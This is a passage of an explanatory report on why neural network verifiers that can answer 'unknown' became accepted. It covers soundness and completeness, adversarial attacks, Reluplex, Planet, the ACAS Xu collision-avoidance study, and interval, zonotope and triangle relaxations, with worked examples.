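# Why researchers came to accept neural network verifiers that can answer "unknown"

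## What a neural network verifier can answer

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Interest in verification grew in the 2010s, as engineers began to consider networks for aircraft and cars and researchers found that tiny changes to an input can alter a network's decision. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green once a single pixel changes colour. They concede that the example is somewhat artificial. Still, ordinary testing cannot rule out such errors, because even a small image has far more variants than anyone could test.

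The best-known early verifiers were designed to either prove that a requirement holds or find an input that breaks it. From about 2017, many researchers moved to faster tools that sometimes answer "unknown", though their proofs are meant to be just as trustworthy. The reason for this shift is not obvious, because an engineer who gets "unknown" seems to learn nothing about whether the network is safe.

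### Networks and properties

A trained neural network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns another list. A classifier returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The network is made of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Most verification research deals with the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space is divided into regions and the network computes a single linear formula within each region.

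Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an example small enough to work by hand. From two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it computes:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0) gives z₁ = z₂ = 1, then z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, so the outputs are 4 and −9.

A *property* is a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for all of them. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes it as an implication: if x lies in a set X, then f(x) lies in a set Y. For the small network, X might contain every pair of inputs between −1 and 1, and Y every output with y₁ ≤ 7. Current tools read the network from one file and the constraints from another, written in a shared language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives that language a formal grammar and semantics.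 In the field's annual competition, the constraint file describes an input that would violate the property, and a tool proves the property by showing that no such input exists.

The standard case is *local robustness*, the property that a network's classification stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a given one. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the allowed set contains every picture made by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.01. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) note in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that most other verification tasks translate into questions of this kind, which partly explains why so much of the literature is about local robustness. The guarantee is local, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover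 another photograph outside the allowed set.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, treats verification as a minimisation problem. The quantity to minimise is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If its minimum over all allowed inputs is positive for every rival, the network is robust around the given input. A method that computes the minimum exactly can determine whether the network is robust. A method that uses less computation finds only a lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound for every rival proves robustness, but if a bound is negative, the true minimum may still be on either side of zero.

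### Holds, violated, unknown

Suppose a verifier returns "holds". That is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and the user has no quick way to check it. A verifier is *sound* if every "holds" it returns is true. (Probabilistic certificates weaken exactly this: by Li and colleagues' definition, the method must refuse to certify a non-robust input only with some stated probability, such as 99.9%.)

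A "violated" answer is easier to check. The tool is claiming that a *counterexample* exists, an allowed input for which the output breaks the condition, and anyone who has the counterexample can run the network on it. When two tools disagree, the organisers of the annual competition therefore place the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation, and they run its counterexample through a fixed reference program (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

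"Unknown" means that the tool has neither proved the property nor shown a violation. The small network illustrates how a tool can return this answer. In this example, both inputs stay between −1 and 1, and we consider three conditions on y₁.

The input (1, −1) gives z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2, so y₁ = 6, which violates the property y₁ ≤ 5.

A crude bound, which takes little arithmetic, is enough to prove that y₁ ≤ 9. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can exceed 2, so z₁ and z₂ are each at most 2, and y₁ is at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8.

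For the property y₁ ≤ 7, the same calculation again gives an upper bound of 8, which is too high for a proof. The property does hold, because the largest value y₁ reaches is 6. The bound is loose because the calculation allows z₁ and z₂ to equal 2 at the same time, but z₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and z₂ only at (1, −1). A tool that has only this bound should therefore answer "unknown". It would be wrong to answer "violated" because 8 is more than 7, a mistake that Liu and colleagues say solvers that approximate can make.

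A verifier is *complete* if it is sound and, given enough time and memory, always either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. In this report, an *incomplete* verifier is a sound one that may stop with "unknown".

Not all authors define completeness this way. Liu and colleagues give two definitions in the same survey. In their introduction, an algorithm is complete if it reports that a property holds whenever it does hold. In their formal definition, a solver is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) and *FAME* (2026) use wording close to the introduction's, while Kwiatkowska and Zhang adopt the formal definition. Li and colleagues call a method complete if "not verified" guarantees that an adversarial example exists, that is, a nearby input that the network misclassifies. *Solving Probabilistic Verification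 Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) makes it part of soundness that counterexamples are genuine, and defines completeness as reaching a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

For a sound tool that always finishes, it makes little difference whether completeness means proving every true property or never returning "unknown". If the tool proves every true property, then its failure to prove one shows that the property is false, even if it finds no counterexample. The definitions differ for tools that can run out of time. Taken literally, "never returns unknown" excludes an exact solver that reports "unknown" when it reaches its time limit. It also includes a program that runs forever and returns nothing. Liu and colleagues rule out such a program by listing termination as a separate requirement. König and colleagues allow for time limits by saying that a complete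 algorithm decides correctly "when given sufficient resources to be run to completion".

The terms borrowed from statistics are more likely to mislead. *FAME* describes soundness as the absence of false positives, while *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the absence of false negatives. Both descriptions mean the same thing, because *FAME* counts a certificate as a positive result and the 2022 survey counts an alarm as one.

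### Timeouts

In practice, every run has a time limit. Ladner and colleagues define a competition problem as a property, a network and a *timeout*, and a run that reaches this limit without a decision is also called a timeout. Their scoring gives 10 points for a correct answer and subtracts 150 for a wrong one. A timeout, a crash and an "unknown" all score zero. A tool that guessed "holds" would need to be right about 94% of the time to break even, so a developer who doubts a proof does better to have the tool return "unknown".

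A timeout and an "unknown" look the same to the person waiting for a result. SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution, have also long returned "unknown" both when they run out of time and when their methods can't settle the question. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard that defines their common language, allows the answer when a search is inconclusive because of resource limits, the solver's own incompleteness, or other reasons. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial for the widely used solver cvc5, gives a command that requests the reason.

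The reason for an "undecided" result matters because the remedies differ. When a complete verifier times out, its search is unfinished, and more time might finish it. Because exact verification is NP-complete, that could take an hour or a century, and usually nobody can tell in advance which. More time would not help a pure bounding method, which in the example above reached 8 after a few additions and had nothing left to compute. It would need a tighter way of bounding or a way to break the problem into easier pieces. A user who sees only "undecided" cannot tell whether to wait or to change tools.

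### Attacks

Anyone who only wants a counterexample can skip the proof and go looking for one. An adversarial attack is such a search, and the usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work on robust training. It starts from a random point in the allowed set. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct label, and moves every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If the step has left the allowed set, the method projects the point back in:

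xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here Π is the projection. After some number of steps, the attacker checks whether the network mislabels the input. If it doesn't, the attacker starts again from another random point.

An attack that succeeds finds a counterexample, but one that fails doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. Mądry and colleagues investigated how much evidence a failure provides by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which they took as evidence that attacks using only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. They also wrote that their exploration "does not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima", and any such maximum could be a counterexample.

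In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built networks with counterexamples that common attacks miss. They trained 26 networks with a two-part loss. One part trained the network to misclassify chosen points by a small margin, and the other trained it to withstand attacks everywhere else. They then removed every planted point that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 counterexamples. The experiment shows that a network can withstand strong attacks and still not be robust, but because these networks are artificial, it doesn't show how often ordinary networks have counterexamples this hard to find.

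Attacks are cheap, so many verifiers run one first and start on the expensive proof only if it fails.

### Counting a hundred images

In a hypothetical example, a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images. The PGD attack finds counterexamples for 20 of those 90, and a sound verifier proves another 60 locally robust. For the remaining 10, the attack found no counterexample and the verifier either answered "unknown" or ran out of time.

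Researchers want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every allowed change. The 10 misclassified images and the 20 successfully attacked images do not count toward it, so it is at most 70%. It is at least 60% because the verifier proved 60 images robust. Any number of the 10 undecided images might be robust, so these results cannot narrow the range further.

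*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, here 60%. It is a lower limit on the network's true robust accuracy, and it depends on the verifier as much as on the network. If a weaker verifier managed only 35 proofs for the same network, certified accuracy would drop to 35%. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because a better attack could only lower it. Mądry and colleagues reported that their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against an iterative attack, so its true robust accuracy on those images is at most 46%.

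The lower limit also depends on the verifier's soundness. If even one of the 60 "holds" answers is false, the true figure could be 59%. This can happen because, as Roy and colleagues point out, solvers often treat a network as if it computed with real numbers, when the deployed version uses rounded floating-point numbers.

Certified accuracy can also be misleading when comparing networks. Suppose a second network also classifies 90 images correctly, but the verifier proves only 50 of them robust and the attack breaks only 5. Its certified accuracy is ten points lower than the first network's, but its true robust accuracy lies between 50% and 85%, so it may well be the more robust of the two.

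## Exact decision procedures as the goal, 2010 to 2017

Research on verifying neural networks began with approximation. Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) presented NEVER, a program that tries to prove limits on a network's output. Their test network predicted the position of a robot arm's hand along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. Its three hidden neurons used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, rather than a ReLU. The training data held 141 positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace. Pulina and Tacchella wanted to know how far outside that range the network's predictions could stray.

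Solvers cannot, in general, reason exactly about the logistic curve, so NEVER encloses the curve in a staircase of boxes and passes the boxes to a solver. If the solver finds no violation among the boxes, the network has none either. If the solver finds one, NEVER runs the real network on a point from the middle of the offending region. If the network behaves correctly there, the violation is a *spurious counterexample*, one that exists only in the approximation, and NEVER makes the boxes slightly narrower and tries again.

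The first attempt proved that predictions stay within 0.65 metres of the centre. A limit of 0.575 metres took eleven rounds, and at 0.55 metres NEVER found a real counterexample. The loop stops only with a proof or a genuine violation, never with "unknown", so Pulina and Tacchella were already seeking a definite answer, even though each step was approximate. Greater precision slowed the solver sharply, however. For the 0.65-metre limit, it took 0.13 seconds with the original boxes, 30 seconds with boxes a tenth as wide, and about 27 hours with boxes a hundredth as wide.

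Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, approximated in the opposite direction. They wanted to find the distance from an image to the nearest input that the network labels differently. They first wrote the problem exactly, with an either-or condition for every ReLU, but judged it intractable. They then removed these conditions by fixing each ReLU on or off, as it is at the original image. This limits the search to the region around the image where the network is linear, and searching it took about 1.5 seconds per image on a small digit classifier. Any misclassified input found there is real, but a closer one may lie outside the region. The method therefore tends to overestimate robustness and, as with an attack, failing to find a misclassified input does not prove that none exists.

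In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) criticized past work on ReLU networks for relying on "significant simplifying assumptions". They said that Bastani and colleagues, by using a single linear region, verified only an approximation of the desired property. They also criticized a method by Huang and colleagues that replaces the infinitely many inputs around a point with a finite sample, because its proofs hold only if the sample represents all the inputs in between. Their objection to Pulina and Tacchella's approach was that it had handled at most 20 hidden neurons.

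Both assumptions they criticized can hide a real violation. A sound verifier avoids this problem even if it sometimes answers "unknown". The 2017 argument for exactness was therefore partly an argument for soundness, and later researchers could accept "unknown" without giving up soundness.

### Why engineers wanted a decision

Certification was the most pressing reason. *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post, quotes a 2003 survey's conclusion that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification". Katz and colleagues had a concrete case in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system then under development for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified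 aircraft hardware. Forty-five small networks could replace the table and took up less than 3 megabytes.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that simulation was not enough for a network, which gives advice across a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds.

A decision is also useful when the property does not hold, because the counterexample is a specific situation that an engineer can replay, compare with the intended behaviour and add to the training data. When an approximate tool raises an alarm, the engineer still has to work out whether the problem is real. In the 0.575-metre test above, NEVER raised ten false alarms before it reached a proof.

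Spurious counterexamples still had some value. Pulina and Tacchella added them to the training data, labelled with the network's own answers, and retrained the network. NEVER could then prove a tighter limit, 0.45 metres instead of 0.575. Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for the improvement, and they noted that retraining could also make a previously provable limit unprovable.

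### Deciding by cases

The small network from the previous section shows what an exact method does. Its first output is y₁ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The crude bound left undecided whether y₁ ≤ 7 for inputs between −1 and 1.

Every ReLU has two *phases*. It is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it returns zero. If we fix the phase of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear formula. The last ReLU never receives a negative number, so only z₁ and z₂ need a choice:

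- If both are active, y₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂, which is at most 6.
- If only z₁ is active, y₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only z₂ is active, y₁ = 3x₁ − 3x₂, which is at most 6.
- If neither is active, y₁ = 0.

No case exceeds 7, so the property holds. In a larger network, each case is a linear programming problem, meaning a search for numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve such problems quickly, but n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. An exact verifier is practical only if it can skip nearly all of them.

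### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming, to handle ReLUs. It searches for a violation using the allowed inputs, the network and the negation of the required output condition as constraints.

Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables. The backward-facing variable b is the ReLU's input, a weighted sum from the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable f is its output. The rest of the network consists of linear equations between these variables, which simplex can handle. The only nonlinear requirement is f = max(0, b), which Reluplex allows to be violated temporarily during its search.

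Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They look for an input between 0 and 1 whose output lies between 0.5 and 1. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the search goes like this:

1. All variables start at 0. The equations hold, but y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. This step is an *update*.
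2. Now y no longer equals f₁ + f₂. Reluplex rewrites the equation as f₁ = y − f₂, which lets f₁ move to 0.5. Rewriting an equation so that a different variable stands alone on one side is a *pivot*.
3. Every variable is now within its limits, but the first ReLU pair is broken, because f₁ is 0.5 while max(0, b₁) is 0. Reluplex repairs the pair by updating b₁ to 0.5.
4. The equation b₁ = x now fails, and a pivot and an update bring x to 0.5.
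5. The equation b₂ = −x fails in turn, and the same kind of repair brings b₂ to −0.5. The second pair is intact, since max(0, −0.5) is 0 and f₂ is 0.

All the constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 is the input they were looking for. The search found it without treating the two phases of a ReLU as separate cases.

Repairing one pair can break another, so the search could loop forever. To prevent this, Reluplex splits the problem once a pair has needed five repairs, a limit that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. One branch assumes that the ReLU is active (b ≥ 0) and the other that it is inactive (b ≤ 0). Because of this limit, the method always finishes in principle. In the worst case it splits on every ReLU, which leaves only ordinary linear problems that simplex can decide.

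Between repairs, Reluplex tightens the limits on its variables. Suppose an equation says v = 2p − 3q. Then v can't be smaller than twice the lower limit of p minus three times the upper limit of q. This is *bound propagation*, the same kind of arithmetic as the crude bound in the previous section. If the new limits show that b is always positive, Reluplex can fix the ReLU as active without a split, and if b is always negative, it can fix the ReLU as inactive. A ReLU whose limits still allow its input to have either sign is an *unstable neuron*, and only unstable neurons can require a split. Each split also adds a new limit on b, which may tighten other limits and fix the phase of other neurons.

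When a lower limit ends up above the corresponding upper limit, this contradiction means the current branch contains no solution. Reluplex then goes back, and can often undo several splits at once. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth.

Katz and colleagues proved that these rules are sound and complete. But the program used rounded arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

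### Why the cases are hard to avoid

*Reluplex* also proves that the verification problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some allowed input produces an output that meets given linear conditions, such as those that describe a violation. NP-complete means that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem with such certificates. Nobody has found an algorithm for any NP-complete problem that avoids exponential time in the worst case.

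The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turn such a formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

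1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Each clause's result is 0 if all three of its values are 0 and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1, because the ReLU removes any surplus above 1. The output is the sum of the results for all n clauses, so it reaches n only if every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

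A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to keep them close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, every input could be ½. The three values in each clause would then add up to 1.5, and every clause would return 1 even when the formula has no solution. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues added the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input, with a very small ε, and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = ½ the expression is 0, which the requirement allows.

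Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, criticised this part of the proof and found a second flaw, in the claim about short certificates. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input itself as the certificate, without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts and saw no reason to doubt the result. Setting ε = ½ is enough to close the first gap, because the added expression then equals |x − ½|, which for x between 0 and 1 is ½ only at 0 and 1.

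Sälzer and Lange used the list of ReLU phases as the certificate. Given the right list, a linear program finds the violating input in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the number of phases to choose.

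Violations have short certificates, but nobody knows of equally short ones for every property that holds, and most complexity theorists doubt they exist. NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, and solvers for other NP-complete problems often do well on the instances people care about. Katz and colleagues hoped this would also be true for neural networks.

### Relaxations inside exact solvers

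*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented another exact verifier, Planet, which uses approximation throughout its search. Planet builds a *relaxation* of the network, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and usually some that the network can't produce. It replaces each ReLU with a few linear inequalities based on bounds on the ReLU's input.

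A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false assignments, then chooses phases for the ReLUs. Before each new guess, Planet checks whether the relaxation still has a solution under the phases chosen so far. If it has none, the real network has none either, so Planet can discard every combination that includes those phases. It also finds and records the few phases that caused the contradiction, so that the search never tries them together again. If the solver chooses a phase for every ReLU, the linear constraints describe the network exactly, and any solution is a real counterexample. Planet therefore remains complete while using the relaxation to speed up the search.

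Ehlers tested how much the relaxation contributes. He took 500 verification problems from a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, and gave them to Yices, an SMT solver, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Both were too slow to be practical. When he added the linear constraints from Planet's relaxation to their input, both became much faster, and Gurobi overtook Planet itself on most problems. Much of Planet's advantage over the two solvers therefore came from the relaxation.

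On a network that classifies handwritten digits, Planet proved in less than two minutes that changes of up to 8% in the intensity of pixels away from the image's edges could not turn a particular 3 into a 4. But at 12%, it reached its four-hour time limit without an answer.

Reluplex also relied on a relaxation, since it works with linear constraints while some pairs of variables violate their ReLU relation. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares this relaxation with Planet's and finds Planet's tighter. Both exact tools therefore already used the kind of approximation that incomplete verifiers rely on.

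Gurobi can take on such problems because a ReLU also has an exact description as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let s be the ReLU's input and z its output, and suppose that s always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, selects the phase:

- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s
- z ≤ uδ
- z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

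If δ is 1, the last line becomes z ≤ s, which together with z ≥ s forces z = s. If δ is 0, the second line becomes z ≤ 0, so z must be 0 and s can't be positive. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that these constraints match the ReLU exactly whenever the bounds are valid. Sälzer and Lange point out that, in general, suitable bounds are guaranteed to exist only if the property limits every input.

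Valid bounds can still be far too wide. A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting δ be a fraction and only later forces it to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used a very large constant instead of computed bounds in their own tests of Gurobi. If that constant is a million, a δ of 0.001 already allows an output of 1,000 from a ReLU whose true output might never exceed 2. Their encoding was exact, but it constrained the ReLU outputs very little before Gurobi started splitting cases. Ehlers's experiment suggests that Gurobi would have done better with tighter constraints.

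### The collision-avoidance study

The main test of Reluplex was on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen.

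Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the networks. The times below are averages over the networks for which Reluplex reached a decision.

| Property | Networks | Result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours |
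| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 38 minutes |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all hold | 11 minutes |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all hold | 5 minutes |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 hours |
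| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | none |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 5.5 hours |

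In total, 130 of the 171 checks ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. This was a remarkable result for networks fifteen times the size of any that Pulina and Tacchella had managed, but the checking was slow. The 41 proofs of property 1 together took 394,517 seconds, more than four and a half days of computing.

The counterexample to property 8 was an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. An exact verifier guarantees that a violation is real, but someone still has to decide whether the property was the right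 one to require.

The timeouts show that a complete method can also end without an answer. Property 7 allows every intruder position and heading in the network's range, and Katz and colleagues blamed the timeout on this large input set and on the particular network. Their robustness tests show a similar effect of input set size under more controlled conditions. For one input point, they needed 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same within a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, about 22 minutes for 0.05, and about four hours for 0.1. A larger input set usually leaves more neurons unstable, which means more possible cases.

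Before the main study in *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues compared their tool with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast whenever it could finish without splitting cases and ran out of time whenever it had to split, so the search over cases used up the four hours, not the linear part of the work. The very large constant in Gurobi's encoding probably made its splitting worse. All eight problems had solutions to find, so the comparison doesn't show how the tools would have fared at proving that a property holds.

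Katz and colleagues also observed that after Reluplex split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often fixed the phases of all the others. In a network with 300 ReLUs, that means splitting on about 30 and using simple arithmetic to settle the other 270. Proving property 1 took about 37,000 splits per network, whereas a search without bounds might have to consider 2³⁰⁰ cases.

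## Bounds in place of decisions, 2017 to 2019

Reluplex handled most neurons with simple arithmetic on bounds, and only its case splits could grow exponentially. A verifier that uses bounds alone avoids this growth but sometimes answers "unknown". Several groups built such verifiers between 2017 and 2019, which differ mainly in how they describe the set of values a layer can produce.

A network with a single input is enough to compare them. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it computes

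y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The output is 0 while x is negative, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5, so its true maximum is 0.5. A bounding method isn't given this maximum and has to calculate an upper limit from the two ReLUs.

### Intervals

The simplest method keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron, and a ReLU changes them to max(0, l) and max(0, u). The same arithmetic produced the crude bound in the first section, and Reluplex also used it between repairs.

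The weighted sums become a short formula if we describe each interval by its midpoint c and its half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b computes

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. For n neurons fed by n others, that is about 2n² multiplications. An ordinary run of the network needs n² for the same layer, so bounding the network with intervals costs about as much as running it twice.

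In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU receives a value between −1.5 and 0.5 and returns one between 0 and 0.5. The computed upper limit of y is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, twice the true maximum. The first ReLU returns 1 only when x is 1, and the second then returns 0.5, but intervals do not record that both values depend on the same x. In a deep network this loss of precision happens at every layer, and each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

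### Why the bound can be trusted

The limit of 1 is correct, however loose it is. Let S be the set of all combinations of neuron values that the network produces on allowed inputs, and let R be a relaxation of S, meaning a set that contains S. The largest y in R is then at least as large as the largest y in S. So if y stays below some limit throughout R, it stays below that limit for every allowed input to the network. If y exceeds the limit somewhere in R, the network may or may not exceed it, because that point may lie outside S.

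A verifier can build R one layer at a time. It starts with a shape that contains every allowed input. For each kind of layer, it needs a rule that takes a shape containing everything that can enter the layer and returns a shape containing everything that can leave it. By induction, the last shape contains every possible output. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU layers and max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch of an image.

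The argument doesn't depend on how tight the rules are. A designer can replace a slow, tight rule with a fast, loose one and lose some proofs, but the remaining proofs are still valid. The designer can't take similar shortcuts with an exact solver, because a solver that skips a case without justification may miss a real violation.

### Zonotopes

The AI2 verifier can use intervals, but Gehr and colleagues got better results with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of error terms that each lie between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share an error term, which records that their values move together.

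Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them lets x₁ range from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3. They also give a zonotope that contains the points:

- x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂
- x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃

Suppose the next layer computes 2x₁ − x₂, and we want to prove that the result is never below −2. The box gives a lower bound of 0 − 3 = −3, so the proof fails. The zonotope gives 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which is at least −2, so the proof succeeds. Its bound is tighter because x₁ and x₂ share ε₁, and half of ε₁'s effect cancels in the subtraction.

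A weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same form, so linear layers lose no precision. The loss comes from the ReLUs. AI2 cuts the zonotope at zero into an active and an inactive part, applies the ReLU to each, and encloses both results in one new zonotope. Both the cut and the enclosure can add points that the network never produces.

AI2 can also delay the merger and keep several zonotopes, up to a fixed limit that was between 2 and 128 in the experiments, which is a bounded form of case-splitting. Gehr and colleagues found that AI2 could prove stronger robustness properties this way than with a single zonotope, but warned that precision of this kind can become "prohibitively costly". One of the first incomplete verifiers for networks of realistic size therefore already combined bounding with some case-splitting.

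A cheaper way to handle an unstable ReLU is to enclose it between two parallel lines. If its input s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ds ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ d(s − l), where d = u/(u − l).

The gap between the lines becomes one new error term. In the example, the first ReLU lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and the second between 0.25x − 0.125 and 0.25x + 0.25. Subtracting the second's lower line from the first's upper line gives y ≤ 0.25x + 0.625. The upper limit of y is now 0.875, down from 1, because part of the dependence on x cancels.

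The improvement requires more computation because each error term has to be multiplied by the weights separately. A layer of n neurons with k error terms takes about n²k multiplications. For an image, k starts at the number of pixels that may change, and each unstable neuron adds one more error term.

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), from the same research group, replaced AI2's general-purpose zonotopes with DeepZ, a version designed for networks. DeepZ also handles tanh and sigmoid, smooth curves that some networks use instead of the ReLU. An exact method that works by fixing phases can't handle these, because a smooth curve has no finite set of linear pieces to choose from.

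### The triangle relaxation

Parallel lines are not the tightest choice. Plot a ReLU's output z against its input s for s between l and u. The smallest convex shape around this bent line, meaning the smallest one with no dents, is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

Planet, the exact verifier in the previous section, already used this relaxation to discard cases.

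The first two inequalities hold for every ReLU. For the third, if s is negative, then z is 0 and the right-hand side is not negative, because s is at least l. Otherwise, z equals s, and the inequality simplifies to s ≤ u, which is true by assumption. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) give essentially this proof in four lines in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. The soundness of a family of verifiers depends on this proof and the layer-by-layer argument above.

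Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle turns verification into a single linear program. In the example, the solver finds a maximum of 0.75 at x = 0.5. At that point, the triangle allows the first ReLU to return 0.75, although the real one returns 0.5. The second returns 0, which is correct.

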